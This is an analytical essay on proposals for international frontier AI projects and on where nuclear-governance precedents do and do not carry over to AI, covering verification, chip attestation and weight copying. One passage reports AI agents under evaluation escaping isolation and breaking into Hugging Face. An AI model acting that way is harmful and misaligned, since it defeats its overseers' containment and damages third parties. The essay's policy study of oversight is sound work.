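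The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could trigger a kill switch. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill wants the switches and the encryption in case the United States tries to take over the data centers once it has AGI, but neither is in his draft treaty.

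A rival should care most about these checks, because states have tolerated dangerous programs mainly when something restrained the country they feared. The checks resemble the devices that Forden and Thomson suggested for disabling centrifuges if Iran seized a shared plant. But American allies would control the shutdown switches, and several of them depend on the United States for their defense. The Soviet Union did not trust a voting rule among NATO members to last, and China might likewise not trust Japan or the Netherlands to shut down an American data center.

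Outsiders in good standing would also get paid access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would agree not to attack members and not to train models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission. Outsiders not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes these terms will discourage outsiders from stealing model weights, spying and racing to develop AI.

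This is like a fuel bank that again requires countries to promise not to enrich uranium, a condition many governments had rejected. The reward is also small for a great power. Half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, China would receive a little under 1% of the equity. It could buy more equity by joining.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States may share a technology it leads and that allies will accept a junior role in return. It is much weaker evidence about rivals. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small enough for Intelsat to ignore. A project that needs a monopoly on AGI could not ignore a competitor in the same way. Armed forces also set up separate satellite systems, so Moscow had little military reason to fear Intelsat. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI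 has higher stakes and more important military uses, but they don't think the differences make the model useless.

The plan also follows Intelsat in starting with interim terms and renegotiating later, which may not suit AI. Allies accepted unfavorable terms in 1964 because the United States promised to renegotiate, and they got better ones nine years later. MacAskill's draft sets the deadline for permanent terms at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might be too strong to need anyone's agreement. Patell and Guest identify this problem with promises.

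MacAskill says that the specifics of his proposal are almost certainly wrong and that he does not plan to research it further. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, and he is not confident that the project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

### An allied project and an inspection agency

Belfield proposes inspections modeled on the nuclear system and a shared AI project modeled on a fighter plane program. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, much as the IAEA does for atomic energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips in large quantities. He thinks the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one because many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled dual-use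 nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The United States and its allies would meanwhile train frontier models together, with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. Belfield's precedent is the F-35, a combat aircraft that the United States developed with allies, who receive technology and contracts according to what they pay. He considers CERN, ITER and the space station poor guides because they were mainly scientific and had no significant military implications. He is right about ITER, which nobody had a reason to attack. But the F-35 only shows how allies can share the costs of a weapon, since they never had to make it acceptable to rivals.

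Allies would probably have no formal votes. The American government would decide after informing or consulting them, and they could object or withdraw. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. Members could use the finished model remotely, or licensed bodies in each country could hold copies of the weights under monitoring. Belfield compares the second option to shipping low-enriched uranium (LEU) from a central plant, although a model, unlike reactor fuel, is not used up. He leaves open what poorer countries outside the project would receive.

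Belfield expects that a rival that cannot win the AI race will give in, negotiate or threaten force, possibly including strikes. He thinks allied membership would reassure the rival, because an American president could not easily plan a surprise attack without the partners finding out. The project would also produce records of its training runs and safety tests, and could show edited versions to the rival. The project might eventually accept inspections like those in arms control treaties.

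The point about surprise would be stronger if the allies had votes, because without them they could warn others or leave but could not stop an attack. Belfield thinks the inspection agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Beijing would then see the agency as Moscow saw Euratom before the IAEA audit, as a group of allies vouching for one another.

The sequence is also awkward, because agreements with adversaries come in the last of five phases, after the allied project has absorbed other Western efforts and gained first claim on the best chips. The Baruch Plan likewise would have restrained the leading power only at the end.

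Belfield suggests that chips could contain hardware that starts a large training run only after several parties approve, which he likens to distributing a veto. He presents this as a way to make smuggled chips useless, but it could also let a rival such as China block a run if it were one of those parties, much as each Urenco partner can block an export.

Belfield summarizes and answers the three main objections to the IAEA analogy. Critics argue that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear energy in 1957, and he replies that tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger. To the objection that software is intangible, he replies that training needs enormous and visible data centers. Critics also say the IAEA itself has failed, but he notes that most assessments of it are favorable. His reply about data centers holds only while frontier training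 stays that large, and he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would greatly weaken the case for his scheme. He also ranks an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely national one.

### A project without the two leaders

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint AI project for "bridge powers", meaning countries caught between the United States and China. Foreign suppliers of AI models can copy these countries' data or cut them off, but countries that don't buy the models may fall behind economically and militarily. Members of the project would pool their computers, researchers and data, govern the project collectively and each have guaranteed access to the results. The project would rely as little as possible on computers that outsiders own or host.

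The plan would start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. Abecassis and colleagues say that matching American or Chinese investment is neither feasible nor necessary in the short term. They hope to make up some of the difference with cheaper methods and with talent, since 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

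Abecassis and colleagues name CERN and Airbus as precedents, but Urenco is closer. Its founders also pooled a dual-use technology to depend less on the United States, but they did so under a treaty that banned weapons use and provided for inspection. Abecassis and colleagues argue that defense planning should not rely on models a foreign supplier can withdraw, so Washington and Beijing would have reason to ask about military uses of the joint model.

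The blueprint is mainly a plan for avoiding dependence. Outsiders would be potential customers for AI more reliable than what they can buy now, and members could use the models as "valuable cards" in future negotiations. Bargaining may be the project's most realistic use. Belfield thinks a project without the United States would struggle to be credible, because East Asian allies need American protection against China. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats allies could use to make Washington share control. Until allies struck such a bargain, though, the project would add another competitor to the race.

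### What governments have agreed to

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but the terms they announced at their September and November 2026 summits included no proposal for a shared frontier project. The European Union has taken some steps toward sharing equipment. Belfield noted in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research modeled on CERN. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to computing sites, and they make their own proposal to use those sites for a joint frontier model with other countries.

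In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two official texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

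Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

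An incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not let either government see inside the other's laboratories or stop a training run, so it offers much less than any of the shared projects would. The two countries have also kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the American Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so it is hard to imagine him submitting an American project to an international body for approval. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

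## Where the analogy to AI fails

Critics often object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for nuclear history to be of much use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. These works acknowledge that AI is intangible, changes faster, belongs mainly to companies and is harder to monitor, and that no AI disaster has created a consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. For a shared or approved AI project, the most damaging difference would be the lack of an agreed line between safe and dangerous work, followed by the ease of copying a model.

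### No enrichment level for AI

An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60% in a country whose reactors run on 4% fuel has reason to ask for an explanation. The percentage means the same thing in every country and every year. AI has no such measure of danger, so governments have mostly relied instead on the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations.

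*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) defends thresholds of this kind. (One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI.) Regulators can count the computing for a training run before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But better training methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. If they halved it every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, which is under the European threshold. By contrast, producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes as much separative work today as in 1946, though centrifuges have made that work far cheaper.

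Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a broad set of tests shows a model matching earlier performance with less computing. That is sensible for a regulator, but rivals would have to keep renegotiating the number each side uses to decide whether to be alarmed.

A threshold on training also does not cover changes people make to a model afterwards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. By contrast, turning reactor fuel into bomb material still requires an enrichment plant and about a quarter of the total enrichment work. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ten examples gave access to abilities the model already had. Still, a rival that knew exactly how much computing went into a model would not know what its owner could make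 it do.

The best reply is that nuclear work was hard to judge too. The same plant can make fuel or bomb material, and the 20% line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is a convention. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have tried to explain why governments managed to control some dual-use technologies and not others, building on the trade-off between transparency and security that Vaynman modeled with Coe. They rated 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them (integration). Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see a great deal else about the military and the economy.

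| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970: hardly any working treaties |

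On this account, the IAEA succeeded because states let its inspectors in, not because nuclear work was easy to interpret. States did so because an inspector could see everything in a civilian nuclear plant and learn little about the country's army or the rest of its industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

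Vaynman and Volpe apply the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). AI's military and civilian uses look alike and are widespread, which puts AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They consider an IAEA for AI fundamentally flawed.

Their research on satellites shows how a technology can enter this zone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American intelligence could tell what the few Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning antisatellite weapons, the Soviets kept asking to include the American space shuttle. The Americans refused but could not show that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration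 told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban might disclose too much, and the two countries did not agree on one.

The theory describes AI in general better than it describes a frontier project. Hospitals and delivery firms use AI, but few sites can train the most advanced models. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about training clusters, which use a lot of power, need cooling and depend on a concentrated chip supply. These features help an inspector find a cluster, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so the inspector might still not know what it was for.

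Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states can limit AI itself, so they want the leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognizable, for instance through cryptographic marks, special chips or separate networks. They note that space rockets and nuclear missiles once stood on similar launch pads, and became easy to tell apart when the superpowers moved the missiles into silos for other reasons. Marks might help a rival tell an armed drone from a delivery drone. But they would do little for a frontier project, because the rival fears a general model that its owner could later turn to military use, and a government that meant to cheat would leave off the mark.

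### A copy takes half an hour

If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes two bytes to store, the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second could move them in about 27 minutes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, as people often do to run models on cheaper machines, would cut the transfer to less than seven minutes.

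A partner that copied an AI model would have the finished product, and the other partners might not notice because they would still have their own copies. No member of an older program could leave with so much. A partner that quit Urenco could keep the centrifuges on its own soil but not those in the other two countries. A. Q. Khan copied Urenco's designs, but Pakistan then had to buy the parts and learn to run the machines. If Russia left the space station, it would own modules that had relied partly on American solar panels for power.

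An operator can slow copying by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days. But 2 terabytes also fits on a pocket-sized drive. In September 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable government. A joint project would also have insiders who worked for governments that might one day want the weights for themselves.

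Weights are useless without chips, which are physical and can be counted, but running one stolen copy takes few of them. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the uncompressed model. Running the large number of AI researchers that MAIM's proponents worry about, or training a successor model, does take data centers, though. Belfield cites a projection that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

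Few countries have computers on anything like that scale. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. A chip shortage would limit what a small partner could do with stolen weights, but it would do much less to limit China, the rival whose reaction matters most.

Counting chips is also harder than counting uranium. Chips give off no radiation, and smugglers already trade in them. Gomes recounts that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Even at $40,000 apiece, that would be 4,000 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to hold 160 copies of the model in the example.

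### Companies own the frontier

When Baruch made his offer, the American government controlled the technology and nobody was making much money from it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their best models. A government that put their work into a shared project would have to compensate or compel the owners, and would give up tax revenue and jobs along with any military lead.

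Private ownership also makes a rival harder to reassure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the defense analyst Karl Mueller considers whether the United States might deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable so that China could punish it for misusing AI. He notes that this would be difficult because many private firms own the infrastructure and much of it is redundant. He adds that AI companies and their supporters have strong incentives to talk up the power of AGI to attract investment. The Chinese government hears these claims too, and the US government has much less influence than the companies over what people believe about AGI.

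Private ownership need not prevent international control. German utilities own part of Urenco, yet any of three governments can veto its exports. Vaynman and Volpe think AI companies would also accept common rules in return for better-paid government contracts, access to markets otherwise closed to them, and public help with compliance costs. According to Belfield, regulators would need to cover only five to ten very large companies.

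This is a better answer to the point about ownership than to the point about money. The governments behind Urenco agreed on their vetoes in 1970, before the company had a commercial plant. AI companies already have customers and investors who would resist a foreign government's veto over the companies' next products.

### Negotiators are slower than the technology

Governments signed the ITER agreement twenty-one years after Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed a joint fusion project at their summit. The IAEA's board approved its nuclear fuel bank more than four years after the first pledge, and stocking the bank with uranium took another nine years. Neither delay mattered much to security, because waiting barely changed the value of the fusion reactor or the uranium.

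METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, that length had doubled about every three months since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that slower rate, the length would grow about twentyfold in eighteen months, which is how long ITER's members argued over a site. METR now considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so negotiators may not know how far the technology has advanced while they talk.

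Open models, whose weights anyone can download, shorten the time further. Gomes points to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and claimed rivaled the leading closed models. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model only four months earlier. Open models still trail the best closed ones. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Even so, a project that took years to negotiate could end up supervising abilities that outsiders already had from models they had downloaded.

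Governments can move faster when they want to. Russia's space agency proposed merging its station with NASA's in March 1993, and Russia formally joined that December. Governments can also agree on a procedure and settle the details later. For example, Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the AI Act's computing thresholds without a new law. An international project would need someone with similar authority, but states have usually been reluctant to let an official change the limits on a rival's dangerous work without a vote.

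### Inspecting what owners most want to hide

Urenco's inspectors can tell whether a plant has made weapons-grade uranium without seeing how the centrifuges work. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone can do the same for a frontier model. They expect an effective check to expose algorithms, training data and plans for using the model, the things its owner most needs to protect from competitors and foreign armed forces.

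Such concerns have blocked inspections before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security arrangements, found that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might reveal proprietary information. The treaty still has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret biological weapons program, which other countries learned of from defectors.

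Arms control worked better for chemical weapons, even though chemistry is at least as common in industry. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention make routine visits and can investigate suspected violations. Companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. But chemical weapons had only a narrow role in most armies, so inspectors were unlikely to learn much about the rest of a country's forces. AI may become more closely tied to other military systems, in which case inspections could reveal more about them.

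Most recent proposals try to avoid the problem by checking chips instead of software. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that would cap the operations a chip can perform, require a license for it to keep working, or restrict which other chips it can connect to, so that nobody could join many small groups into a training cluster. Gomes emphasizes attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of its configuration and the kind of work it has done. Chips that could not produce this evidence would have their computing capped. A sealed area inside the processor would keep the model private.

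Belfield describes a simpler check. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. This check is similar to the swipe sampling that inspectors do at enrichment plants.

Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification Hatz reviews, thinks that methods like these could make AI no harder to verify than nuclear arms if governments develop them early. Governments have not yet done so. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use. Gomes adds that chips already in use lack the new features and that nobody has run attestation on a large scale.

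Even if the hardware worked, a country that makes its own chips would have to convince its rivals that it had not built in a way to bypass the controls. The chips would also measure only computing, so they could enforce a threshold but not show whether it was still set at the right level. Missing a small, efficient training run below the threshold would matter more each year.

### An advantage that may not level off

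Once a country can reliably answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, extra warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau for AI. If a lead keeps becoming more valuable, a rival may never be able to accept being second safely. The superpowers agreed on the NPT when each could already devastate the other. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz discusses, doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

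The political scientist James Fearon offers the best counterargument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks nuclear weapons will keep limiting what any lead in AI can achieve. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an AI-planned first strike would have to succeed without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Building a perfect missile defense would involve much the same difficulties. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent.

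If Fearon is right, China has less reason to fear conquest than MAIM's proponents suppose, and less reason to risk a war over an American data center. His argument does little to reassure countries without nuclear weapons, and it reduces the risk of war only if leaders believe it. Mueller warns that a government may attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible, and Miles Brundage, another contributor, shares this worry.

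Rough equality would make a deal fairer than the one Baruch offered, but it may not help as much as it seems to, either. In a model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and others, which Hatz also reviews, closely matched competitors can be particularly dangerous.

### Approval does not keep a system under control

A rival that trusted everyone involved in an approved project might still fear that they would lose control of their AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. International approval would not have prevented the break-in, and a government that expected a much more capable system to escape would have a reason to stop the project, whoever owned it.

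Nuclear plants can also harm the neighbors by accident, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that a reactor or a bomb does not adapt to its surroundings as an intelligent system might. Rivals have sometimes helped each other with nuclear safety. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz also reviews, finds that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. A shared AI project could bring a rival's engineers into the safety work. But even engineers with the power to halt a run could not reassure the rival much if nobody knew how to make the system safe.

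### Differences that have aged

Zaidi and Dafoe listed eleven differences between AI and early nuclear technology in March 2021. Some describe AI less well now.

| Difference in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies lead AI, while states controlled nuclear technology | Holds |
| AI research is mostly public and international | Partly out of date: leading companies keep their best weights secret |
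| AI is widespread and easier to enter | Mixed: models are much cheaper to use, but the best cost far more to train |
| AI's dangers are subtle or seem fantastic | Partly out of date: real incidents have occurred |
| AI accidents are harder to manage | Holds |
| Nuclear work is easier to verify and its supply chain easier to control | Disputed: the chip supply chain has fewer companies |
| AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau | Disputed by Fearon |
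| Atomic talks followed a catastrophic war | Holds |
| Hiroshima had shown the danger | Holds: no AI disaster compares |
| The superpowers had more directly opposed interests than today's powers | Weaker: the United States now restricts China's access to chips |
| The great powers knew less about one another | Probably holds |

AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima, but this may matter less than critics assume. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists technologies with physical effects, such as nuclear fission and chemical weapons, alongside the treaties that govern them, and contrasts them with intangible information technologies. The list also includes spaceflight, and governments signed the Outer Space Treaty without a prior catastrophe in orbit. More than 20 governments, including those of China and the United States, acknowledged serious risks from AI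 at a British summit in 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues, but the governments did not agree on what to do about those risks.

### What survives

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ this much. It can supply concepts, as Mutual Assured Destruction did for MAIM. It can provide warnings, such as a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI. It can also make bold ideas respectable, since serious officials once proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium.

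She is probably right, although her selection of 43 works favors that conclusion. She included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so work by anyone who thought the history irrelevant was unlikely to qualify. Her three uses are also modest. A rival's earlier restraint helps predict whether it would spare an AI project only if the reasons for that restraint also apply to AI.

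The reasons that concern governments, rather than the technology, apply most directly to AI. Moscow wanted restraints on West Germany that would start early and last, and that demand did not depend on anything specific to uranium. Neither did Moscow's complaint about the order of steps in the Baruch Plan, and fast progress in AI would make that order matter even more.

Protection that relied on physical possession, such as keeping Urenco's first plants outside West Germany, carries over less well to AI. Putting an AI project's data centers in several countries would spread out the chips in the same way, but any host might copy the weights. The closest match to Urenco's black-box plants is a model that members can use remotely without holding the weights. A host that took over the data center could still try to extract the weights, and members elsewhere would depend on the host to keep the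 service running, much as Iran depended on France for Eurodif's uranium.

Fuel banks are a poor model for AI because running an AI model does not use it up, so a supplier would lose its influence over any country that had a copy. Chips are more like fuel, since they wear out and fall behind newer ones. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. A supplier could stop sending new chips to a country that misbehaved, but it could not take back model weights it had already transferred.
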